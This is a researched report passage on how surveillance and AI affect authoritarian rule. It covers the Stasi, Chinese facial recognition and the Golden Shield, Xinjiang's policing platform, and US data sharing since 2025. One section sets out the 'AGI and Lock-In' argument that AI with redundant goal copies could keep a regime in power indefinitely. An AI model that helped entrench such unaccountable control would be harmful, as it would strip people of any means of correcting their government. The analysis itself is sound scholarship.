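Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, worry more about rulers who trust their software too much. In a democracy, people whom an algorithm treats unfairly can protest, sue or complain to a newspaper, and sometimes the government corrects the fault. A dictator has silenced most of those people, so the same fault can grow unnoticed.

Suppose two districts contain equal numbers of dissidents, but prejudiced police send 60 officers to one and 40 to the other. If arrests are proportional to the number of officers, 60 per cent of them will happen in the first district. A model trained on the arrests will estimate more dissidents in the first district and recommend the same split next year. If the police then move even more officers there, the error will grow, and the arrest records will appear to justify each move.

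Subordinates can also corrupt the data before it reaches any model. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, the technology worked well enough, but the people who had to use it were afraid of the consequences. Local officials punished a doctor who raised the alarm and kept news of the outbreak from Beijing.

Farrell later described the 2022 article's arguments as "plausibility claims" rather than tested findings. They are plausible, but they do not show that deluded rulers lose power. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials exaggerated harvests, the state took grain that the villages could not spare, and tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961, yet the party stayed in power. Bad information can make a regime deadlier without shortening its rule. The argument is therefore more hopeful than the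 history supports about how soon such regimes will fall, and it gives no reason to expect them to do less harm while they last.

### Targeted repression and backlash

The models that predict more control start from the harm that indiscriminate repression does to the ruler. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that indiscriminate violence tends to backfire, because people have little reason to obey an army that may kill them anyway. Selective violence gives them a reason to obey, but it requires accurate information.

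A simple calculation shows when repression pays. Suppose a share *a* of the people arrested are real opponents, and each wrongful arrest turns *r* friends or relatives of the victim into new opponents. Repression reduces the number of opponents only if

a > r(1 − a), or equivalently a > r / (1 + r).

If each wrongful arrest creates two new opponents, arrests reduce opposition only when more than two-thirds of those arrested are real opponents. With a list that is 9 per cent correct, like the one from a single screening with 99 per cent accuracy, arrests reduce opposition only if every ten wrongful arrests create fewer than one new opponent. A second independent screening makes the list 91 per cent correct, and arrests then reduce opposition even if each wrongful arrest creates ten new opponents.

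Better targeting spares many innocent people from arrest, but it also makes repression worthwhile for rulers who would otherwise have held back. The political scientist Xu Xu argues that it can also harm people who are never arrested, because a ruler who can identify his opponents has less need to keep everyone content with public services.

These models assume that the ruler wants only to stay in power. The Soviet police who filled quotas with people chosen at random did so to frighten the population, not because they lacked an accurate way to identify opponents. A government with that aim may use better information to terrorise more people.

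### Behaviour that is harder to fake

In Wintrobe's model, subjects hide their opinions by voicing support for the dictator. A record of movements, purchases or phone calls is harder to falsify, because a person has to change what they do. A member of a banned church can praise the government in a survey and still pray at a friend's flat every Sunday. To keep those visits out of her phone's location record, she has to stop going or leave the phone at home, and a phone that never moves on Sundays is also a clue. If she stops going, the government has changed her behaviour without learning what she believes.

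Anastasopoulos and Lian mention Chinese citizens who adapt to surveillance by wearing masks, using coded language and moving from public posts to private chats. But each precaution makes it harder to organise with strangers, and the protest in Town B depended on people seeing one another.

Records of people's movements also need interpretation. Somebody who visits a dissident may be a fellow organiser, a cousin or a plumber. A model can learn to tell them apart only from earlier cases in which the police found out who the visitor was, and there are few of those in a country with little open dissent. The authoritarian data problem therefore affects behavioural records too. It probably affects them less than speech, because a state with linked records can check one kind of evidence against another.

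### Dependence on human cooperation

A dictator needs other people to carry out his orders. According to the Independent Institute's review of Wintrobe's book, dictators build networks of loyalty because their followers know that nobody can punish a dictator who breaks his promises. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a related "punisher's dilemma" from other research, in which the agents of repression demand more pay as the threat grows, until the ruler may be unable to afford them.

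Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists help with "principal-agent loyalty problems", the difficulty of getting subordinates to do what their superior wants, as one of AI's advantages for autocrats. Suppose reading a million people's messages takes 7,000 staff, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the plan. The chance that nobody leaks it is less than one in a thousand. If an AI model does the reading and 20 technicians run it, that chance rises to 98 per cent.

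Replacing soldiers with automated weapons would matter even more, because the ruler would depend on fewer lieutenants. Kuran weights each person by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Soldiers also watch one another before deciding whether to obey, so a mutiny can spread the same way as the protest in Town B. Ceauşescu fell when the Romanian army changed sides.

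A dictator who relied on automation would depend more on the people who control the machines. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. An engineer with the right passwords could become as dangerous to him as a general. Automation therefore protects a ruler more clearly against popular uprisings and disobedience in the ranks than against a coup, unless he also monitors his own circle.

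### AI lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman take the argument about human cooperation to its extreme. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and have an institution pursue them for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. An AI system could keep exact copies of its goals, and of the minds that interpret them, and compare the copies to find errors.

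Keeping more copies makes it much less likely that a majority will be corrupted at once. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and technicians restore any damaged copy from the majority at the end of the year. With five copies, a majority is corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With eleven, this happens about once in two billion years.

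The arithmetic holds only if the errors are independent. If every copy misunderstands the founder's goals in the same way, comparing them will not reveal the mistake. The argument also requires an institution strong enough to defeat any rival, and AI that reliably does what the founder intended, which developers do not yet know how to guarantee. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would be possible if those problems were solved, and do not claim that a permanent dictatorship is likely.

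If they are right, the dictator's dilemma would matter much less to how long a regime lasts. Wintrobe's ruler needs to know what people think because they might overthrow him. Kuran's model assumes, following David Hume, that the power to govern rests on public support. A government whose police, soldiers and officials were all machines could remain in power even if everybody hated it and it knew very little about why.

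### Assumptions and possible tests

The models disagree mainly about facts that researchers could in principle observe.

| Disputed assumption | Who relies on it | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened people's data conceals what a ruler needs to know | Wintrobe, Yang | AI systems go on failing in crises even with newer models and foreign data |
| Wrongful arrests cost the ruler support | Anastasopoulos and Lian, Kalyvas | Governments loosen surveillance after anger about its mistakes |
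| Nobody corrects errors that reach the top | Farrell and colleagues | Leaders with more AI still learn of local disasters late |
| Behaviour gives away silent opponents | Defenders of targeting | Police arrest organisers before protests begin, and few bystanders with them |
| Machines can replace people who might disobey | Feldstein, Finnveden and his co-authors | A ruler survives after much of his army or police has deserted him |

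Two of these assumptions can both be true. Wrongful arrests may be damaging and surveillance may be good at preventing them, in which case the calibration dilemma is real but small. The last observation would be decisive, but nobody has yet seen a government run without human soldiers and police.

Long periods of calm don't help researchers choose between the models. In Kuran's model, a country on the edge of revolt looks just like a secure one, and a country whose police quietly remove every organiser also has no protests. Failures of surveillance are also easier to notice than successes, because the news covers revolts but usually not the arrests that prevent them. Researchers can get more useful evidence by comparing protests and arrests before and after surveillance arrived in places that adopted it at different times, such as Chinese districts that installed facial recognition in different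 years.

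## Field studies of surveillance in authoritarian states, from the Stasi to AI

Economists and political scientists have compared places under heavier and lighter surveillance within East Germany and within China. Both states were already authoritarian before the data begin, so the comparisons can show how much harm surveillance did and perhaps whether it helped the regime last. They offer no direct evidence on whether surveillance can turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

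### Informers on either side of a district border

The Stasi placed more informers where it expected trouble, which makes their effects hard to measure. If people in a closely watched town trusted one another less after 1990, the distrust may have come first and led the Stasi to place informers there. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, used East Germany's internal borders to avoid this problem.

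The country had 15 districts, which made almost no policy of their own because Berlin decided nearly everything. The Stasi was an exception. Each of its district offices chose how to watch its own territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore be alike in most ways except the number of informers. In the 2019 version of the article, which is also the source of the figures below, Lichter and colleagues proceed as follows:

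1. For each county, they divide the number of active informers in the 1980s by the population. The average was 0.38 per cent, and the range was from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent.
2. They pair each county at a district border with a neighbour on the other side.
3. They predict each county's figure from the average of the other counties in its district. This isolates the district office's general policy from local peculiarities, such as an unusually active opposition.
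4. They compare how people from the two counties fared after reunification, using a long-running German survey. Everyone counts as belonging to the county where they lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved.

The table shows the estimated effect of about 1.4 more informers per thousand residents, which is one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the average.

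| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

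The effect on trust is small, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The effect on income is larger, and Lichter and colleagues compare it to losing 0.6 years of schooling. They think surveillance probably lowered incomes by reducing trust, since people who trust others less invest less in education and start fewer businesses.

The paired counties had not differed noticeably in turnout, extremist votes or unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s, so older differences are less likely to explain the results. But the pairs also differed only slightly in surveillance, by about 1.2 informers per thousand residents for neighbouring counties in the same district and about 1.5 for those across a district border. A district office that recruited more informers may also have opened more letters and ruined more careers, so the estimates are best read as effects of the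 Stasi as a whole. Because every county had informers, the study compares heavy surveillance with heavier surveillance and may understate the full harm.

### The collapse of 1989

The Stasi had precise knowledge of its declared opponents. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, and considered about 60 of those members the hard core. At the end of August its minister, Erich Mielke, asked his commanders whether they were about to face another uprising like that of June 1953. One assured him that they were not, because preventing it was their job. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. The Wall opened a month later. Protesters began occupying Stasi offices in December. Officers had already destroyed some of the files, but most survived.

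Most of the people in the Leipzig crowd could not have been on a list of 2,500 activists. This fits Kuran's account of preference falsification, in which people who had seemed content join a revolt once it begins. The government still had enough armed men in Leipzig to fire on the crowd, but it lacked the will to do so. It also lacked the support of Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who was not going to send troops to rescue it as his predecessors had in 1953.

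East Germany had an unusually large secret police, even for the Eastern bloc. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had fewer secret policemen for their size, yet their communist governments also lost power in 1989, so the extra surveillance does not seem to have kept East Germany's government in power longer. But all four governments depended on Soviet protection, so their fall is closer to one piece of evidence than four. The Stasi, along with the Wall and the Soviet garrison, may also have helped East Germany go 36 years without a major uprising. East Germany's collapse shows that a dictatorship can know a great deal about its people and still fall, but we can't tell from it whether less surveillance would have made the government fall sooner.

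### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to measure what AI does for a dictatorship. Their article, *AI-tocracy*, is about facial recognition and shares its main title with Cao, Li and Yue's article on censorship. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news, and about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies.

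They first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more facial recognition technology. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that the police were mostly reacting to it.

This makes it harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police who expect trouble buy more equipment, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, rain, thunder and visibility helped determine whether anyone protested locally, and the police obviously do not control the weather. The question was whether weather that favoured unrest produced less of it where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, their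 main result is

unrest = 0.92W − 0.23(W × A) + other terms,

where W is how favourable the weather was to unrest and A is the amount of facial recognition the local police had bought by the previous quarter. Both are in standard deviations from the average. In a place with average equipment, A is zero, and one unit of favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92. In a place with one unit more equipment, it raises unrest by 0.69, which is a quarter less. This is a reduction in the effect of the weather, and does not mean that the total number of protests fell by a quarter.

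The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is wide, running from almost nothing to about half. Two further checks make the result look more believable. Facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the reduction probably did not happen just because some places had more modern governments. High-resolution cameras alone also had no clear effect, but cameras and facial recognition together reduced the effect of the weather by more than half.

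The camera result is some of the best evidence that AI surveillance is more than a faster version of an old activity. The police had the footage either way, but it seems to have made a difference only when software could identify the people in it. A year after buying the software, police departments were also hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

Only about a quarter of the events in the data were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats. Police who are good at preventing unrest may also be good at keeping it out of the news, although Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for more and less sensitive events. The data also end before November 2022, when protests against the zero-COVID policy broke out in cities full of cameras. Beraja and colleagues show that AI made local unrest less likely, but they do not claim that China's stability rests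 mainly on AI. Preventing local unrest helps a regime last only if that unrest might otherwise have grown into a threat to the regime.

### Arrests and public spending under the Golden Shield

Fewer protests could mean that the police are arresting organisers, that people are too frightened to turn up, or that the government is meeting their demands. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, looked for evidence of the arrests. Xu argues that a ruler who can identify opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. If so, better surveillance should lead to more political arrests and less generous public services.

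Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police information system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. In its first phase, local police built databases containing residents' photographs, identity numbers, addresses and household members, and connected them to similar ones across the country. They kept a second list of people they considered a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports scanned identity cards. Linking these records, which required no AI, allowed the system to alert local police when a blacklisted petitioner, someone who takes complaints to higher authorities, booked a ticket to Beijing. The police then sent officers to stop the journey.

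About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and Xu treats the other 280 as having finished later. Security spending then rose about 12 per cent more in the early group's counties than in the others, or about 4 per cent more by a more cautious calculation.

The second phase added street cameras in some 650 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. After the cameras arrived, these counties had about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13. That is a large proportional increase but only about 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. Xu's figures come from a US congressional commission's database, which can include only cases that outsiders hear about, so the true number is probably higher.

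The table shows how average annual spending per county changed in the early group, relative to the others, after the first phase.

| Type of spending | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Public security | 29 million yuan more |
| Welfare | 31 million yuan less |
| Agriculture | 10 million yuan less |
| Education | No clear difference |

Spending on welfare and agriculture still grew, but more slowly. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending, so Xu thinks that increase cannot explain all of it.

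The findings on repression are more convincing than those on public services. Some of the extra security spending may have paid for the surveillance system itself, and the early group consists of prefectures that won awards for finishing on time, whose police chiefs may have been unusually ambitious. But the spending problem does not affect the data on arrests, which had followed almost identical paths in the two groups of counties before the last and largest wave of cameras. The second-phase results for services are mixed. Pilot counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected and produced less grain, but there was no clear change in welfare homes or school enrolment. Grain is also an odd measure of a government's generosity, because the cameras were meant for cities, and counties that were turning farmland into suburbs would have produced less grain anyway.

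By 2017 the difference in political prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most of the active dissidents by then, or that dissidents had learned to hide. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that the effect of surveillance on everyday obedience also fades. Chinese citizens who know they are under surveillance follow rules more closely at first, but less closely as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. Studies that cover only the first few years may therefore exaggerate how much control surveillance gives a government in the long run.

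Digital surveillance may also do less social damage than the Stasi's surveillance did. Xu argues that digital surveillance relies less on human agents and is easier to disguise. If the harm that Lichter and colleagues measured came mainly from people discovering that their friends were informers, a government that spies through phones and cameras could avoid much of it, and would lose less of the trust and economic growth that help to keep it in power.

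### The people behind China's cameras

The political scientist Minxin Pei, who considers China today closer to totalitarianism than to authoritarianism, thinks outsiders pay too much attention to the technology. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), he argues that Chinese surveillance still depends on the Communist Party's organisation, which has about 100 million members and a presence in nearly every neighbourhood, university and large workplace. He estimates from published local government figures that between 0.73 and 1.1 per cent of the population are informants, perhaps as many as 15 million people. This is close to the Stasi's share. Police and neighbourhood officials also keep lists of people they consider troublesome and visit them before important anniversaries and party meetings.

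The party built most of this before facial recognition worked. It also divided the work among several agencies, which Pei thinks keeps any one of them from becoming strong enough to threaten the leadership. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, likewise describes digital technology merging with grassroots organisations under Xi, China's leader since 2012.

Pei's argument is compatible with the measured effect of facial recognition, because software that identifies a protester is of little use unless someone then follows up in person. If Pei is right, though, the Chinese results probably depend on having enough people to do this. A government that bought the same cameras but had no such party might see a much smaller effect.

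### Xinjiang's policing platform

China has taken surveillance furthest in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The authorities began a campaign of mass detention there in late 2016, and credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to one million. Police and other officials used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains much of how it worked. The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app.

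The platform linked each person's records through their national identity number. Officials entered details such as height, blood type, religious and political status, relatives, bank account and the colour of the family car. The platform also collected information automatically from checkpoints, cameras, petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that detected nearby phones. The police also held fingerprints, iris scans and DNA samples from residents aged 12 to 65 and could link them to the same number.

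The platform sent officials an alert when something departed from what its designers considered normal. The following table gives some of the triggers.

| Trigger | What the official had to find out |
|---|---|
| A home used an unusual amount of electricity | Whether the residents had new appliances, were renovating, or could not explain it |
| Someone bought petrol for another person's car | How the driver knew the owner |
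| A phone, car or identity card had gone "off-grid" | Where it was and why it had disappeared |
| Someone had been abroad "too long" | Why they had left and whom they knew there |
| Someone's relative had a new phone number | Why the relative had changed it |

The app also prompted officials to check phones for 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. It listed 36 types of people for special attention, and treated avoiding the front door or not socialising with neighbours as grounds for suspicion. Most of the triggers did not mention religion or ethnicity, and few had any clear connection with terrorism.

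After an alert, the steps were usually these:

1. An official visited or questioned the person, and often searched their phone.
2. The official chose an explanation from a menu on the app and recorded whether the person seemed suspicious.
3. The police investigated suspicious cases further, and some of those people went to the camps.
4. Others remained at home but could not leave their registered area, enter public places or go abroad. If they tried, an alarm sounded at the checkpoint. For people on its lists, the app gave officers three options, which were to collect more information, hold the person for questioning, or make an immediate arrest.

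One man told Human Rights Watch that after his release from a detention centre he moved about freely for a week, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police advised him to stay away from public places. Officers found WhatsApp on another man's phone. He told them that new phones in the country where he lived came with it installed, and when they asked for a receipt, his wife sent him one. The authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

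Documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 show that in one week of June 2017, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to internment camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The authorities wanted to detain anyone who might be untrustworthy, so they did not count false alarms as failures.

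No other known case shows so clearly how linked records can bring one group under almost total control. But this control relied less on advanced AI than the government advertised. Much of the platform seemed to follow simple rules, such as telling officials to investigate when a driver was not the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not establish how far the central system used more complex analysis. Cameras at some checkpoints recognised faces, but officials did most of the work of judging people. The authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch families, and one official described colleagues whose eyes were red from keeping up with the alerts. The app also graded officials on how well they completed their tasks, and those who failed to carry out the campaign risked detention themselves.

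The workload supports Pei's view that the system depended heavily on people. Newer AI could reduce this dependence, since a language model could write the questions, compare the answers with the file, and decide which cases deserved a visit. The system could then run with fewer officials or extend the same scrutiny to many more people.

The wish to detain Uyghurs came from the party's leaders, and officials could have filled many of the places in the camps without the platform. But it gave them a steady supply of names and a way to restrict millions of people's movements. The old hukou rules tied almost everyone to one place. In Xinjiang the police could let most people travel to work while confining those on their lists, so they had much of Mao's control over movement with less damage to the economy.

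### Language models in Chinese policing and censorship

The data in all these studies predate the widespread use of large language models. Evidence about how these models are used comes mostly from leaks, government documents and user accounts that AI companies have closed. It shows what Chinese officials and their suppliers are trying to do, but not how well their efforts work.

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples of sensitive writing, which somebody had assembled for a language model that would flag similar posts. They included a complaint about police officers who extorted money from business owners, and an old saying that when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter. A keyword filter would miss the saying's political meaning, but a language model can recognise it as a comment on what happens to a fallen leader's followers. Such models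 could therefore make it harder to evade censorship with euphemisms, which is a common tactic. However, the leak gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether newer models have overcome Yang's authoritarian data problem.

OpenAI has reported several cases of users seeking help with surveillance. In February 2025 it closed accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring Western social media for posts about protests against China. The users claimed that the tool sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who had wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" Uyghurs travelled. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built the system. The Golden Shield had made almost the same comparison twenty years earlier, so the language model added only help with writing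 the proposal.

A case from February 2026 fits Pei's argument better than the idea of automated repression. OpenAI reported that a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports about a campaign to intimidate critics abroad. According to those reports, the campaign employed hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government, found in *The Party's AI* (2025) that Chinese institutions are developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. Until recently, the police needed officers who could read these languages, and those officers often came from the minority they were watching. A model removes the shortage of such officers and the risk that a reader will sympathise with the writer.

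### Exports of surveillance systems

Many governments now buy surveillance systems from abroad. In 2019 Feldstein found that at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined used AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies supplied 32. About half of the advanced democracies he examined used such systems.

Repression at home seems to have helped Chinese facial recognition companies sell abroad. According to Beraja and colleagues, a company became about three times as likely to begin exporting after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Within two years it had also produced about ten more software products than would otherwise have been expected, an increase of nearly half, and many of them were for commercial customers. Police contracts can give a company both money and government data that it could not get elsewhere, which help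 it develop the products that foreign buyers use.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. These countries showed no such preference for American AI, or for other advanced Chinese technologies. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

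Research on surveillance exports comes closest to the question of onset here, because some of the buyers were still democracies. But the order of events is unclear. A president who intends to weaken the courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan, and the unrest that prompts the purchase may itself damage a country's institutions. To show that the cameras contributed, researchers would need a factor like the district borders or the weather, which affected surveillance or unrest for reasons unrelated to the government's plans.

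China also exports its internet controls. In September 2025 journalists and researchers reported on more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar with equipment for filtering and monitoring internet traffic. In Myanmar, the equipment went to a military dictatorship that had seized power in 2021 and was trying to survive a civil war.

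Pei doubts that governments importing Chinese surveillance equipment can reproduce the Chinese system, because they lack an organisation like the Chinese Communist Party. That is a good reason to expect weaker results in Ethiopia than in Xinjiang. It is less reassuring for the future, because AI that reads, sorts and decides can partly substitute for such an organisation.

### Surveillance by elected governments

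Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (October 2026) finds that both democracies and dictatorships use technology in ways that erode human rights. The London campaign group examines facial recognition, the extraction of data from phones, spyware, the interception of communications, and social media monitoring, with examples from countries including Britain, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

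Privacy International defines "authoritarian use" to include making the surveillance of vulnerable communities seem normal, so the term does not imply that a country is becoming a dictatorship. The group also looked for abuses, as Seltzer and Anderson did with population data. Its report is therefore good evidence that abuses happen in many places, but it does not show how often surveillance leads to them.

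Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in more detail, including Xinjiang's platform, Moscow's facial recognition network, British facial recognition vans and American number-plate readers. They found that democracies and autocracies shared many of the features that make abuse possible, such as the use of administrative records for law enforcement and safeguards that staff ignored. They had expected these features to differ greatly. Six systems, chosen partly because English-language documents about them were available, are too few to show how common these features are. But the findings do suggest that something other than the technology itself protects people in London from what happens in Xinjiang.

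Two of the elected governments in Privacy International's chapter on spyware fared very differently. In Poland, security services used Pegasus, an Israeli program that takes over a phone, against the politician who ran the opposition's campaign in the 2019 election. The governing party won that election but lost power at the next one, in 2023. In El Salvador, researchers found that Pegasus had infected the phones of 35 journalists and activists between July 2020 and November 2021. The government denied responsibility. In May 2021, President Nayib Bukele's allies in the legislature dismissed the attorney general and the judges of the constitutional court, and Bukele has since removed most of the remaining limits on his power. The spyware may have helped him by frightening journalists and their sources. But he also had a two-thirds majority in the legislature and the approval of more than 80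 per cent of voters in most polls, so his allies could probably have dismissed the judges without it.

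## The linking of government databases in democracies

The United States has never had a national population register. Federal agencies keep separate files on tax, pensions, health care and immigration, and for half a century the law has restricted how they may combine them. Since 2025 the government has combined several of these files, often to find people it wants to deport. Courts have stopped some transfers and allowed others, so recent American experience tests how well old legal limits restrain a government that wants to loosen them.

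### The National Data Center and the first computer files

In the mid-1960s the Social Science Research Council, an organisation of academic researchers, proposed a National Data Center to bring together the federal government's statistical records. According to History News Network, its purpose was to make research easier and improve national statistics. But to combine one person's records from several agencies, the centre would have had to keep identifying information, and critics saw this as the beginning of a file on every citizen. A House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy attacked the plan in 1966, and Congress never funded it. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) treats the subcommittee's 1965 hearings as one of the origins of that law.

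*Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), written by the legal scholar Alan Westin and his colleague Michael Baker for the National Academy of Sciences, examined how computers had changed record-keeping. It drew on visits to 55 organisations, including police forces, banks and government agencies. Most had moved their existing files and habits onto the computer. They were not collecting more intrusive information than before, and they often left the most sensitive material on paper. But the computers made records more complete and easier to exchange.

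Premise 3 of the track-record argument was roughly right for the computers of 1972. According to Creative Computing (1976), Congress accepted that computers had not caused the basic problems, although they tended to magnify the injuries. Westin and Baker still wanted legal limits in place before the technology improved.

Soon afterwards, a Senate committee under Frank Church showed how much abuse had been possible with the old methods. It found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over two decades. The Internal Revenue Service had kept intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups and had investigated some taxpayers for political reasons. The FBI had a list of at least 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency. In a television interview in August 1975, Church said that if a dictator ever took charge, the technology of the intelligence agencies could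 enable the government "to impose total tyranny", and nobody would be able to fight back. He was warning about how long a dictatorship might last, and did not claim that the technology would cause one.

### The Privacy Act and the matching rules

Congress responded with three laws that still apply.

| Law | What it forbids | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act, 1974 | Disclosing a federal record about a named person without that person's written consent | Twelve, including "routine use" and sharing within an agency |
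| Tax Reform Act, 1976 | Giving tax information to other agencies | Purposes that Congress has listed, under strict conditions |
| Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, 1988 | Comparing files by computer to check benefits, recover payments or vet federal staff without a written agreement | Many matches for statistics, law enforcement and national security |

"Routine use" is the broadest of these exceptions. *Access to Agency Data and Information Technology* (Jaikaran, Fiorentino et al., 2025) explains that an agency may share a record for any purpose "compatible" with the one for which it collected the record, if it publishes a notice and gives the public 30 days to comment. An official who deliberately breaks the Act faces a fine of at most $5,000. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it covers only files from which an agency retrieves information by a name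 or other identifier, so it may not cover officials who search a mass of text by description, as AI now lets them do.

By 1986 US agencies were routinely comparing payrolls with welfare rolls, a practice called computer matching. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that electronic processing had eroded the protections of the Privacy Act of 1974, and described a de facto national database that no law had created. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which was meant to control matching, requires agencies to describe each match in advance, estimate the savings, and verify the results. According to the Office of Justice Programs, agencies must also give people a chance to refute adverse information before they lose a benefit.

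The safeguards depend heavily on officials policing themselves. A board of senior staff in each agency approves its matches, and the agency head appoints most of the board's members. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, also sits on the board, but President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. Jaikaran and colleagues note that even before the dismissals, outsiders had trouble finding out how many matches were under way.

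### Records shared since 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team ordered to modernise federal technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) records that by early February plaintiffs had filed several lawsuits over DOGE's access to agency files.

*Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, a White House order of 20 March 2025, required agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, and to withdraw within 30 days any of their own guidance that prevented sharing. It also required data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by contractors.

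The order's stated purpose is reasonable. Federal auditors estimated that agencies made $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year, and comparing files is a good way to find some of them. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, objects that a president cannot repeal an Act of Congress by order, and the order applies only as far as the law allows. A bill, *H.R. 6749* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would turn the order into a statute.

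Officials soon used the wider access for purposes other than finding fraud. The table lists five of the main cases and a significant ruling in each.

| Records | Recipient | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security files | DOGE | June 2025: the Supreme Court allowed access while the case continued |
| Taxpayers' addresses | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | September 2026: an appeals court upheld a block |
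| Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes | ICE | December 2025: a judge allowed addresses and other basic details of people in the country unlawfully, but not health records |
| Food stamp applications held by states | Department of Agriculture | October 2025: a judge blocked the demand for the states that had sued |
| Social Security and immigration files, checked against voter rolls | State election officials | November 2025: a judge declined to block the checks |

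The best-documented case involves tax records. ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field. The IRS handed over 47,289 records before a judge intervened.

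An appeals court unanimously upheld that judge's decision (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records "without any individual review". The injunction is preliminary, so the court has so far found only that the arrangement is probably illegal (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

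The citizenship checks use a system called SAVE, which the Department of Homeland Security originally ran to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In spring 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records so that states could check citizens too, in bulk and for free. States ran tens of millions of voters through it before the department published the notice that the Privacy Act requires. A judge declined to stop the checks but said she doubted they were lawful.

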